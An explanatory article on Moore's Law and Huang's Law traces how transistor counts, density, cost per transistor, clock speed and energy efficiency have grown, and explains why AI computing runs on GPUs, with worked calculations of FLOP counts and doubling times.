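# Moore's Law, Huang's Law and the supply of computing power for AI

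## Chips, operations and growth rates

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace. It dates from a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, who reasoned from the cost of making each component. Huang's Law is the more recent claim that graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for artificial intelligence (AI), improve at AI work faster than Moore's Law would suggest. It is named after Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest seller of those processors. Both are growth rates observed across a series of products, not laws of nature, and each rate depends a good deal on what the observer chose to measure.

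### Transistors, wafers and nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Circuits of transistors store numbers and do arithmetic, and a chip is a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries billions of transistors and their wiring. Grunewald and Phenicie describe how chips are manufactured in *How AI Chips Are Made*. A factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon typically 300 millimetres across, and builds the circuits up in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed chemical leaves bare. Every step treats the whole wafer at once, so trillions of transistors are built at the same time. Machines then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A finished processor holds one or more dies in a protective package, and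 the package of an AI chip also holds stacks of fast memory. Contaminants and other flaws ruin some of the dies, and the share that works is called the yield.

Chipmakers introduce their manufacturing technology in generations, or process nodes, with names such as "7-nanometre" or, at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, N3 and N2. The number originally gave the length in nanometres (billionths of a metre) of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current. Each generation shrank the features on the chip by about 30 percent in both directions, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and the same piece of silicon held twice as many. In the 1990s the names stopped matching the gate length. They still show the order of the generations, but they no longer correspond to any length on the chip. The engineering journalist Samuel K. Moore points out in *The Node Is Nonsense*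 that transistors of the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's 22-nanometre transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates.

Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better yardstick, but a node has no single density because some circuits pack more tightly than others. The highest figure Samuel Moore found was the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre, for a block of memory cells on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* gives a group of device engineers' figure of 38 million for the leading edge at about the same time, counting only logic transistors. Densities from different years are comparable only if they are for the same kind of circuit.

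### Why AI runs on graphics processors

A computer's general-purpose processor is its central processing unit, or CPU. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as special hardware for drawing three-dimensional scenes, which requires repeating the same short calculation for every part of an image. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its CUDA programming platform compares the two by how they run threads, which are series of operations carried out in order. A CPU runs a few tens of threads and finishes each as fast as it can, while a GPU runs thousands of slower threads and gets far more work done in total. A GPU uses more of its chip for arithmetic and less for control circuits and caches, which are small memories that keep data close at hand.

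Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, need this kind of bulk arithmetic. A network consists of layers, each with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To produce each output number, a basic layer multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the products, using a different set of weights for each output. The weights form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Developers feed in many examples at once, so the inputs form a matrix too, and the layer multiplies the two matrices. Training alternates this forward pass with a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors and also consists mainly of matrix multiplications. Matrix multiplications accounted for 99.8 percent of the operations in training one layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, according to *Data Movement Is All You Need*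 (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020).

### Counting operations

A small case shows how the counting goes. Let matrix A have two rows, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and let matrix B have two columns, (7, 9, 11) and (8, 10, 12). To get the top-left entry of the product, multiply the first row of A by the first column of B, number by number, and add:

1 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 11 = 58

The other three entries come out the same way, as 64, 139 and 154. Each entry takes three multiplications, each with an addition to a running total, so the whole product takes 4 × 3 = 12 "multiply-adds". A multiply-add counts as two operations, which makes 24. In general, as Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* sets out, an M × K matrix times a K × N matrix takes M × N × K multiply-adds, or 2 × M × N × K operations. (Somebody working with pencil and paper would need only 20 here, because the first product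 in each entry has nothing to join. The hardware adds it to zero anyway, and for large matrices the difference is negligible.)

None of the four entries depends on any other, so four workers could compute them at the same time. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each, a realistic size in AI, produces 67 million entries and takes about 1.1 trillion operations. These entries are also independent, so a GPU can use its thousands of threads to compute far more of them at once than a CPU can with its few tens.

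A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Many documents write "FLOPS" for both the number of operations and the speed, so the reader has to tell from context which one they mean. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

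### Peak performance and precision

The speed on a chip's specification sheet is its peak performance, and it comes from multiplication, not from a stopwatch. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* goes through the sum for the A100, the company's leading AI chip of 2020. The chip has 108 processing blocks and a clock that ticks 1.41 billion times a second. On each tick a block can do 1,024 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers, and each of those is two operations:

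108 × 1.41 billion × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 312 trillion FLOP/s

A block reaches that count using matrix units, circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Nvidia calls its version the Tensor Core. The first generation, from 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices per tick, which by the formula above takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds.

Precision is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that the chip uses to store each number: 32 in the format FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. More bits give more exact numbers but take more memory and circuitry. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The A100, for example, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 156 trillion in TF32, Nvidia's format for 32-bit work on matrix units. Because a chip's peak speed depends on the precision, a peak figure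 is of little use unless the precision is given with it.

Real programs run slower than any of these peak rates, mainly because numbers have to travel between the processor and its memory. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) compares the 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second that Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do with the 3.35 trillion bytes a second that its memory can deliver. To run at full speed, the chip must do about 600 operations for every byte moved. Large matrix multiplications reach that ratio because they use each number thousands of times, but simpler steps, such as adding two lists together, fall far short. When Ivanov and colleagues measured BERT in 2020 on an older GPU, the 0.2 percent of operations outside matrix multiplication took 39 percent of the running time, and the well-tuned training software of that period reached only about 30 percent of peak.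 The exact shares have changed since then, but data movement is still the main cause of the gap.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses theoretical peak performance because it means the same thing for every GPU since 2007, and no benchmark covers them all. The paper also warns that Nvidia computes its peaks at a "boost" clock speed, which a chip can hold only for a limited time. Estimates of training compute have to allow for chips running below their peak. A thousand A100s running for 30 days at 30 percent of their 16-bit peak perform about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, compared with about 8 × 10²³ at full peak.

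### Growth factors and doubling times

Some authors describe hardware progress by an annual growth factor and others by a doubling time. The two carry the same information. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T years it has grown by g multiplied by itself T times, and the doubling time is the T at which this reaches 2:

T = ln 2 / ln g, and in the other direction g = 2^(1/T)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and T is in years. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit an exponential curve with growth coefficient β to their data and give the doubling time as ln 2 / β. This is the same formula, because β = ln g.

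| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.00 | 100% | about 1,000 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 59% | about 100 times |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 41% | 32 times |

Popular accounts of Moore's Law use all three doubling times, often interchangeably. Over a decade, the shortest gives thirty times as much growth as the longest.

Converting between growth rates and doubling times is also a quick way to check a published figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by roughly 40 percent a year and also that it doubles every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while doubling in 2.7 years takes only 29 percent a year. According to the same overview, Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three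 times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100. That comes to 32 percent a year, so the slower figure looks more accurate.

### What the two laws are used to describe

Moore counted components per chip, at first only on the chips that were cheapest per component. Others soon applied his name to different measures. According to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, in the 1980s the law meant a doubling of transistors per chip every 18 months, at the start of the 1990s a doubling of processor power, and later that decade a doubling of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Mollick (2006) concludes that the law only looks like one accurate prediction because several laws replaced one another as the industry changed. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack adds the shrinking size and cost of each transistor, which mattered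 more than the count per chip once most products no longer needed the largest chip a factory could make. Huang's Law usually refers to the speed of one chip, but people also cite it when discussing cost, energy or the AI industry's total computing power.

That leaves seven quantities. Smaller transistors help all of them, but each also responds to other things.

| Quantity | What it measures | What else changes it |
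|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Transistors and other parts on one chip | Larger dies |
| Transistor density | Transistors per square millimetre | Tighter layout, stacked layers |
| Cost per transistor | Manufacturing cost of one transistor | Yield, wafer size, price of equipment |
| Speed per chip | Peak FLOP/s at a stated precision | Matrix units, lower precision, more power |
| Speed per dollar (price-performance) | Peak FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price | All of the above, and the seller's margin |
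| Speed per watt | Peak FLOP/s per watt of electrical power | Lower voltage, lower precision |
| Total compute sold | Combined peak FLOP/s of all chips sold in a period | Number of chips made, customers' spending |

Speed per chip, speed per dollar and total compute sold grow at very different rates, so a doubling time is meaningful only if the quantity is specified. By Epoch AI's estimates, speed per AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling every 18 months, while speed per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years because chips have also become more expensive. Total compute sold has grown faster than either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts its growth at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. Much of that growth comes from making more chips.

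A chip's speed has to be given together with the precision of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's flagship AI chip was the P100 in 2016, at $5,700, and the H100 in 2022, at $34,000. According to Epoch AI, the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which at six times the price makes it about 100 times as fast. That is roughly the ratio between the H100's 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If both chips used 16-bit numbers, the H100 would be about fifty times as fast and do eight or nine times as much computation per dollar.

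## What Moore's Law says and how smaller transistors produced it

In the early 1960s an integrated circuit, a chip with several components built on one piece of silicon, cost far more than the same components wired up by hand. Almost the only customers were NASA and the US military, which needed small, light and reliable electronics. Gordon Moore, Fairchild's research director, argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that integration would soon be the cheapest way to build most electronic equipment. The four-page article, published in the trade magazine Electronics, became famous for the yearly doubling it described, which was one step in that argument.

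### The cheapest number of components

Moore began with the cost per component. Every chip needs a piece of silicon and a package, and for simple circuits these cost about the same whether the chip holds five components or ten. Doubling the number of components therefore nearly halves the cost of each. But adding components also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, because there are more places where a flaw can ruin the chip. The manufacturer has to recover the cost of the defective chips from the good ones. Past a certain point these losses outweigh the savings, so the curve of cost per component is U-shaped.

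Moore gave no formula, but a simple calculation reproduces the shape of his cost curve. Suppose each attempt to make a chip costs $10, regardless of the number of components, n, and each component adds a 2 percent risk of a fatal flaw. The yield is then about e^(−0.02n), and each component on a working chip costs $10 / (n × yield).

| Components per chip | Yield | Cost per component |
|---|---|---|
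| 10 | 82% | $1.22 |
| 50 | 37% | $0.54 |
| 100 | 14% | $0.74 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.73 |

Cost per component is lowest at 50 components, which matches Moore's figure for 1965 because the 2 percent risk was chosen to produce it. If better manufacturing halves the risk to 1 percent, the minimum moves to 100 components and the cost of each falls to $0.27.

Many engineers at the time expected low yield to make it impractical to put several transistors on one chip. Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum that only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked. If failures were independent, a circuit of six transistors that each had a one in five chance of working would work about once in 16,000 attempts. But failures were not independent, because one flaw on the wafer could destroy two neighbouring transistors. Chips with eight transistors had about the same yield as single transistors.

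Moore expected that in 1970 the chip with the lowest cost per component would have about 1,000 components, each costing a tenth as much as in 1965. It would have twenty times as many components as its 1965 equivalent, so the whole chip would cost twice as much. His original law was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, rather than the largest chip a factory could make or the average one. The number of components on that chip had roughly doubled every year, and he thought it would probably keep doing so for at least ten years.

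### Five data points and a forecast

The graph behind this claim had five points and no product names. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes how David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified the five products, all from Fairchild, decades later using a memo and a photograph.

| Year | Product | Components | Exact yearly doubling from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
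| 1962 | Logic gate, used in the Apollo guidance computer | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half of a shift-register stage (probable identification) | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter, for driving number displays | 58 | 64 |

The fit is very good, though it rests on very little data. According to Mollick, the last point was a chip that Fairchild was still developing. Moore extended the line by another ten years and forecast 65,000 components by 1975, since sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give 2^16 = 65,536.

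Moore then checked whether such a chip was physically possible. Fairchild could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 500 to the inch. That allows 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch, provided the wiring ran in layers above them and took up no room. Wafers were already an inch across. Moore did not expect heat to be a problem, because every component on a flat chip is close to a cooling surface. The forecast required tighter packing and better yields, but not smaller transistors, and he thought engineering effort alone would raise yields.

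By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, which meant the industry had achieved nine of the ten doublings forecast for those ten years.

The record in between has more gaps than the usual graph shows. Mollick points out that Moore's updated plot of 1975 has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that he had left those years blank because it was hard to find products close to the limit of complexity. That was reasonable for a graph of what factories could make economically. But when Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in Science in 1977, he dropped the word "complex" from Moore's label, "complex integrated circuits". Readers could easily mistake the line for a history of all chips. Mollick thinks Noyce's articles did much to establish the law's reputation for accuracy.

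### Why the doubling slowed to two years

Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) breaks the growth since 1959 into three factors, which multiply together:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × about 100 (cleverness) ≈ 65,000

The first factor is the growth in the area of the largest chips. The second is the use of narrower lines with narrower gaps between them; line widths fell from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Moore credited the remaining hundredfold increase to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant using more of the surface for working components and less for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components. Of the sixteen doublings, larger chips accounted for 4.3, finer lines for 5, and cleverness for 6.7.

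Moore saw no reason for the trends toward larger chips and finer lines to change soon, but he expected the gains from cleverness to run out as designers removed the remaining wasted space. Intel's new memory chip was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which passes packets of charge along a row of closely spaced electrodes and needs no separate contact for each component. It had almost no wasted space left, so Moore thought cleverness could provide at most another fourfold gain. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Moore predicted that the pace would slow to roughly one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

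Moore predicted the growth rate correctly, but partly for the wrong reasons. Intel gave up CCD memories because they were too sensitive to natural background radiation. According to Mollick, growth therefore slowed almost at once instead of around 1980, so later chips had the growth rate that Moore forecast but fewer components. In 1975 Moore expected chips with several million components by 1985. The Computer History Museum's *1965* puts an Intel Pentium processor at nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, although processors hold fewer transistors than memory chips of the same age.

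### Eighteen months, and doubling performance

Moore first gave the doubling time as one year and later as two. "I never said 18 months," he told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* attributes the 18-month figure to David House, an Intel executive, in about 1975, and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) attributes it instead to the pace of improvement in DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory. From the mid-1970s, a new generation of DRAM came out every three years with four times the capacity of the last, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Both accounts may be true, since Intel made DRAM at the time. When Mollick asked authors who had used the figure, none could trace it to a source.

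Even for memory, the 18-month doubling time applies to the capacity of a whole chip, not its density. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled every 26 months. At that rate, density grows 2.6-fold in three years. To quadruple capacity in that time, each generation of chips also had to have about 1.5 times the area of the previous one.

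The version of Moore's Law in which "performance" doubles began with microprocessors. Their mix of specialised circuits packs less tightly than the repeating cells of a memory chip, so they fell below the line on a graph of components per chip. People plotted their speed instead, in millions of instructions per second, and the curve looked similar enough that they called it Moore's Law too. But speed can double without any increase in the number of components on a chip, which is what Moore's Law describes. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions a second in 1989, and an improved model with the same number of transistors ran 41 million in 1991.

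### How shrinking made transistors cheaper

After 1975 the main source of growth was the shrinking transistor. Each new process node, by cutting lengths to about 0.7, roughly doubled the density. Whether the transistor also gets cheaper depends on what the silicon costs. Flamm writes the relation as an identity:

cost per transistor = cost per mm² of good silicon × mm² per transistor

The cost per transistor falls as long as the cost of a square millimetre of chip rises by a smaller percentage than the density. If the density doubles, each transistor takes up half the area, so it costs less to make as long as the cost per square millimetre rises by less than 100 percent.

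For decades it rose far less than that. Each new node made a wafer more expensive to process, but chipmakers found savings elsewhere. According to IEEE Spectrum, typical yields rose from around 20 percent in the 1970s to 80 to 90 percent by 2015. Wafers also grew from 200 to 300 millimetres around 2002, which gave 2.25 times the area and spread the cost of steps such as etching over more chips. The machines that print the circuit patterns cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier, but they worked 100 times as fast.

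According to figures Intel showed its investors in 2015, the cost of processing a square millimetre rose by 9 percent between the 130-nanometre node of 2002 and the 90-nanometre node of 2004, while the area of an average transistor fell to 0.62 of what it had been. The cost per transistor therefore fell to 1.09 × 0.62 = 0.68 of its old level, a drop of 32 percent in two years, or 18 percent a year. If a chip of 100 square millimetres with 100 million transistors cost $10 to make in 2002, then two years later Intel could make the same design on 62 square millimetres for about $6.80, or keep the chip at 100 square millimetres and fit 161 million transistors on it for $10.90. Moore's Law is usually stated as a count of transistors per chip, so it describes the second choice, but the saving per transistor is the same in both.

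Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor generally fell by 20 to 30 percent a year while the pattern lasted. This range follows from the identity. If the cost of silicon per square millimetre stays constant and a new node halves the transistor's area every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, the cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year (0.5^(1/3) = 0.79). If a new node arrives every two years, as was usual from then until 2014, it falls by almost 30 percent a year (0.5^(1/2) = 0.71).

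These figures are calculated from an idealised pattern, and actual costs and prices have fallen both faster and slower. DRAM prices fell by about 45 percent a year in the late 1970s, much faster than shrinking alone would explain, because engineers were also designing smaller memory cells and stacking the wiring in layers. The decline slowed to 17 percent a year in the early 1990s, after a run of international trade disputes over memory chips. Intel's cost per transistor fell by only about 16 percent a year between 2002 and 2012. Its transistors shrank by 38 percent per node instead of 50, mainly because the wiring in processors was becoming more complicated, and its cost per square millimetre nearly doubled over the decade, an early stage of a longer rise in wafer prices. Flamm is somewhat suspicious of the Intel figures, because a shrink of exactly 38 percent at five nodes in a row looks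 more like a trend line than a set of measurements.

Besides costing less, smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling that held until the early 2000s. Customers therefore had several reasons to buy each new generation.

### A timetable for the industry

Nothing in physics requires a new node every two or three years. A common explanation for why Moore's Law held for so long is that it was self-fulfilling, because companies expected the doubling and planned for it. Moore said in Scientific American that this was true "in one respect", because firms knew they had to keep up with the doubling to remain competitive.

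Firms needed a common schedule because no company can build a node alone. Each node requires new printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, masks, measuring instruments and design software, which come mostly from different suppliers and have to be ready at about the same time. If one supplier is late, everyone else has to wait, and a supplier that finishes two years early has nobody to sell to. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a roadmap meant to speed up the arrival of new nodes. By the end of the decade this had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered the worldwide industry.

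Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, goes furthest in describing this as deliberate. He argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving development at Fairchild and Intel, selling their chips and beating competitors. In his account, Moore and his associates then promoted the law and set up the roadmaps, because Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the equipment and materials. Moore, however, told Mollick that in 1975 he did not think anybody was planning their business around the prediction. He was recalling this thirty years later, so it is weak evidence, but the two accounts are compatible if the forecast began as a sales argument for integrated circuits and became a planning tool once there was a large industry to coordinate.

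The best evidence that the schedule itself mattered is that the interval between nodes fell from three years to two in the mid-1990s, soon after the American roadmap began. Flamm concludes that the coordination apparently worked. But Intel had fallen three years behind the leading memory makers by 1991 and did not catch up until 1997, so some of its two-year pace came from closing that gap.

Competition could also keep firms on pace, even if nobody believed in a law. Mollick's example is the 64-kilobit DRAM of around 1980. American manufacturers tried to build in techniques intended for the following generation, ran into trouble and were late. He argues that in earlier years this would have delayed the whole generation of chips. But Japanese firms had scaled up their existing designs, and they reached the market almost two years ahead and took most of it. Production costs fell quickly with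 volume, so a latecomer had to match the leader's low prices while its own costs were still high.

Roadmaps and competition could not sustain Moore's Law without money and favorable physics. Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, which Moore estimated was a tenth of the industry's total, and a single factory could cost even more. Companies kept investing because cheaper chips attracted new buyers, especially in the computer industry.

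Several widely shared plans failed when the engineering or the economics did not work out. The industry expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but Intel reached that node in 2012 with wafers of the old size, and the larger ones had still not appeared in 2017. Printing with extreme ultraviolet light, which makes finer patterns, was supposed to be ready as early as 2004, but in 2015 chipmakers were still waiting for it and printing their finest layers in two passes. Yearly doubling had held for ten years by 1975, but it stopped when designers ran out of empty space to fill. A shared expectation could decide when firms attempted the next shrink and get their suppliers ready together, but it had much less influence over whether the shrink would work or what it would cost.

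## Where Moore's Law has held and where it has failed

Some versions of Moore's Law have lasted much longer than others. The number of transistors in a leading processor still doubles about every two years, but clock speed stopped doubling around 2005. Density is still rising, though at the pace TSMC currently plans, the density of a whole chip would take about eleven years to double. Engineers disagree about the cost of a transistor, largely because the few companies that know it do not publish it.

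### Transistors per chip

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's B200 of 2024 has 208 billion. That is 90 million times as many, or 26.4 doublings in 53 years. The count doubled every two years on average, the pace Gordon Moore predicted in 1975.

Most of this growth came from smaller transistors. Samuel Moore estimates that between 1971 and 2020 the length and width of a transistor shrank by a factor of roughly 1,000, while the number of transistors on a chip grew about 15-million-fold. Shrinking both dimensions by a factor of 1,000 fits a million times as many transistors in the same area. Larger chips and tighter layouts account for the remaining factor of about 15.

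A single die can hardly get any larger. Lithography machines print a wafer one rectangle at a time, and the largest rectangle they can print, called the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100 already measured 826 square millimetres. For the B200, Nvidia put two dies of about that size side by side and linked them so closely that software treats them as one processor.

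| Nvidia GPU | Year | Transistors | Large processor dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 1 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 2 |

The transistor count rose 3.8-fold in the four years from the A100 to the B200, which is almost two doublings. One came from joining two dies, and the other came from greater density. Each B200 die holds 104 billion transistors, 1.9 times as many as the A100 in about the same area, so density alone nearly doubled in four years. The count grew another 1.6-fold from the B200 to Rubin. The B200 used a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process and Rubin uses its 3-nanometre process. TSMC also gives 1.6-fold as the gain in logic density between those two generations.

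The transistor count depends heavily on the definition of a chip. Gordon Moore meant a single piece of silicon, and by that definition the B200 is two chips with 104 billion transistors each. The American company Cerebras makes a single chip from nearly a whole wafer. Its 2024 model has 4 trillion transistors, nineteen times as many as the full B200, and is made on a process of the same generation.

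Chipmakers can keep joining dies for some time. TSMC (2026) now produces packages with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit, part of which holds memory, and plans a version for 2028 with 14 times the reticle limit and room for about ten large processor dies. Using ten dies instead of two would multiply the transistor count by five even if the transistors did not improve. It would also take five times as much wafer area, so adding dies does not bring the fall in cost per transistor that was the point of Moore's 1965 article.

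### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size, including the thin insulating layer under the gate, and lower the supply voltage by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, because the field is voltage divided by distance. The small transistor therefore works just like the large one.

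A gate's capacitance, C, is the charge it stores per volt, and it is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The gate's length and width and the insulator's thickness each shrink to 0.7 of their previous values, so capacitance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7 of its previous value. The current, I, also falls to 0.7. To switch, a transistor moves a charge of CV, which takes a time of CV/I. Each switch uses energy proportional to CV², so power is proportional to CV²f, where f is the frequency.

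| Quantity | Formula | After one shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | V | 0.7 |
| Capacitance | C = area / thickness | 0.7 |
| Switching time | CV / I | 0.7 |
| Frequency | 1 / switching time | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | CV²f | 0.49 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1 / area | 2.04 |
| Power per unit of area | product of the last two | 1.00 |

If a chip had 10 million transistors, ran at 200 megahertz and used 20 watts, a successor of the same size could therefore have 20 million transistors and run at 286 megahertz, still using 20 watts. It would do 2.9 times as much switching with the same electricity and cooling.

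The voltage part of the recipe failed. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and this leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops. At room temperature it falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, as William Holt, then head of manufacturing at Intel, noted in *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward* (2016). This limit comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, which doesn't depend on the transistor's size.

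A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, so if engineers lower the supply, they have to lower the threshold too, or the circuit slows down. One Dennard shrink lowers a threshold of 0.40 volts to 0.28 volts, and that drop of 120 millivolts raises the leakage a hundredfold. Such increases didn't matter while leakage was a tiny fraction of a chip's power, but by the early 2000s it was a large fraction. The insulator under the gate had also become only a few atoms thick, and electrons were passing straight through it.

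New materials and shapes helped with part of the problem. From 2007 Intel used a different insulator that could be thicker without weakening the gate's control. In 2011 it introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the surface as a fin so the gate can wrap around three sides of it. Neither change avoids the 60-millivolt limit. Holt wrote that conventional circuits lose a lot of performance when the supply drops below half a volt. Supply voltages have stayed near one volt since the mid-2000s.

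If the voltage stays fixed and a shrink still raises the frequency by a factor of 1.43, each transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1). Because there are twice as many transistors in the same area, the power per square millimetre doubles. Even at an unchanged frequency, it rises by 43 percent. A few such generations would have produced chips that no ordinary fan could cool, so designers had to hold the clock speed down, lower the voltage slightly, and switch off idle parts of the chip.

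### Clock speed, single programs and energy

Clock speed growth slowed abruptly after 2004. Intel's fastest processors had gone from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling every two years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

The speed of a single program (strictly, a single thread) levelled off more gradually, because designers still found ways to do more work in each clock cycle. John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture puts the growth at 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, which doubles speed every 20 months. Growth then dropped to 23 percent a year until 2011, 12 percent until 2015, and about 3.5 percent for the next three years, a rate at which speed takes 20 years to double.

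Meanwhile the number of transistors kept growing, and manufacturers turned to using them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only when a program can split its work into pieces that run at the same time. Most programs of 2005 could not do this. The matrix multiplications in neural networks can be split this way, which is one reason AI hardware kept improving quickly when ordinary processors did not.

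Gains in energy efficiency slowed too, though less than gains in clock speed. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip designer AMD reexamined the data and found that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years. Over ten years the older rate gives an 83-fold gain and the newer one a 14-fold gain. Epoch AI gives a similar doubling time of 2.7 years for leading AI chips.

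AMD reported a faster improvement in its laptop processors, which it said became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. But it measured efficiency in typical use, when a laptop is idle most of the time, so much of the gain can come from savings in idle power. Those savings matter very little for an AI chip that runs day and night.

TSMC has said that "energy-efficient compute" rose more than 140-fold between its 28-nanometre process and N2, according to SemiWiki. The two processes are about fourteen years apart, so efficiency would have doubled every two years, faster than Koomey's revised rate. Much of the gain probably came from better circuit design, not from the transistors alone. The power savings that TSMC advertises for each step from 16 nanometres to N2 (55, 30, 34 and 25 to 30 percent) multiply to a six- to sevenfold gain, and the single step from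 28 to 16 nanometres is unlikely to have supplied the remaining twentyfold.

### What node names hide

The density gains that TSMC states are much smaller than its node names imply. Shrinking lengths to 0.7 times their previous size doubles the density, so if node names were actual lengths, going from "3 nanometres" to "2 nanometres" would make room for (3/2)² = 2.25 times as many transistors.

| Step | Gain the names imply | Gain in logic density | Gain in chip density |
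|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to N7 | 5.2 | 3 | not given |
| N5 to N3E | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| N3E to N2 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| N2 to A14 | 2.0 | 1.23 | 1.2 |

N3E is the main version of the 3-nanometre process, and A14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. TSMC's own pages give the logic figures for the first three steps and the chip figure for N2. The 1.3 for N3E comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*.

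The size in a process's name doesn't match the size of any part of the chip. At the 5-nanometre node, according to Samuel Moore, the minimum distance from the start of one gate to the start of the next is 48 nanometres, and for wires it is 36. Multiplying the two distances gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy, here 1,728 square nanometres. Paolo Gargini, the chairman of the industry's roadmap group, proposed in 2020 that companies label their processes with these two distances and the number of transistor layers, which would have made the 5-nanometre node "G48M36T1". The proposal didn't catch on. Companies still give each new process a number roughly 0.7 times the last one, and the smaller number now stands for a general improvement in speed, power and density.

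Density growth slowed more recently than Dennard scaling ended. TSMC's logic became three times as dense between its 16-nanometre process in 2015 and N7 in 2018, so its density was still doubling about every two years. From N5 in 2020 to N2 at the end of 2025, logic density grew 1.9-fold, a doubling time of about six years, and the density of a whole chip grew only 1.5-fold, a doubling time of about nine and a half years.

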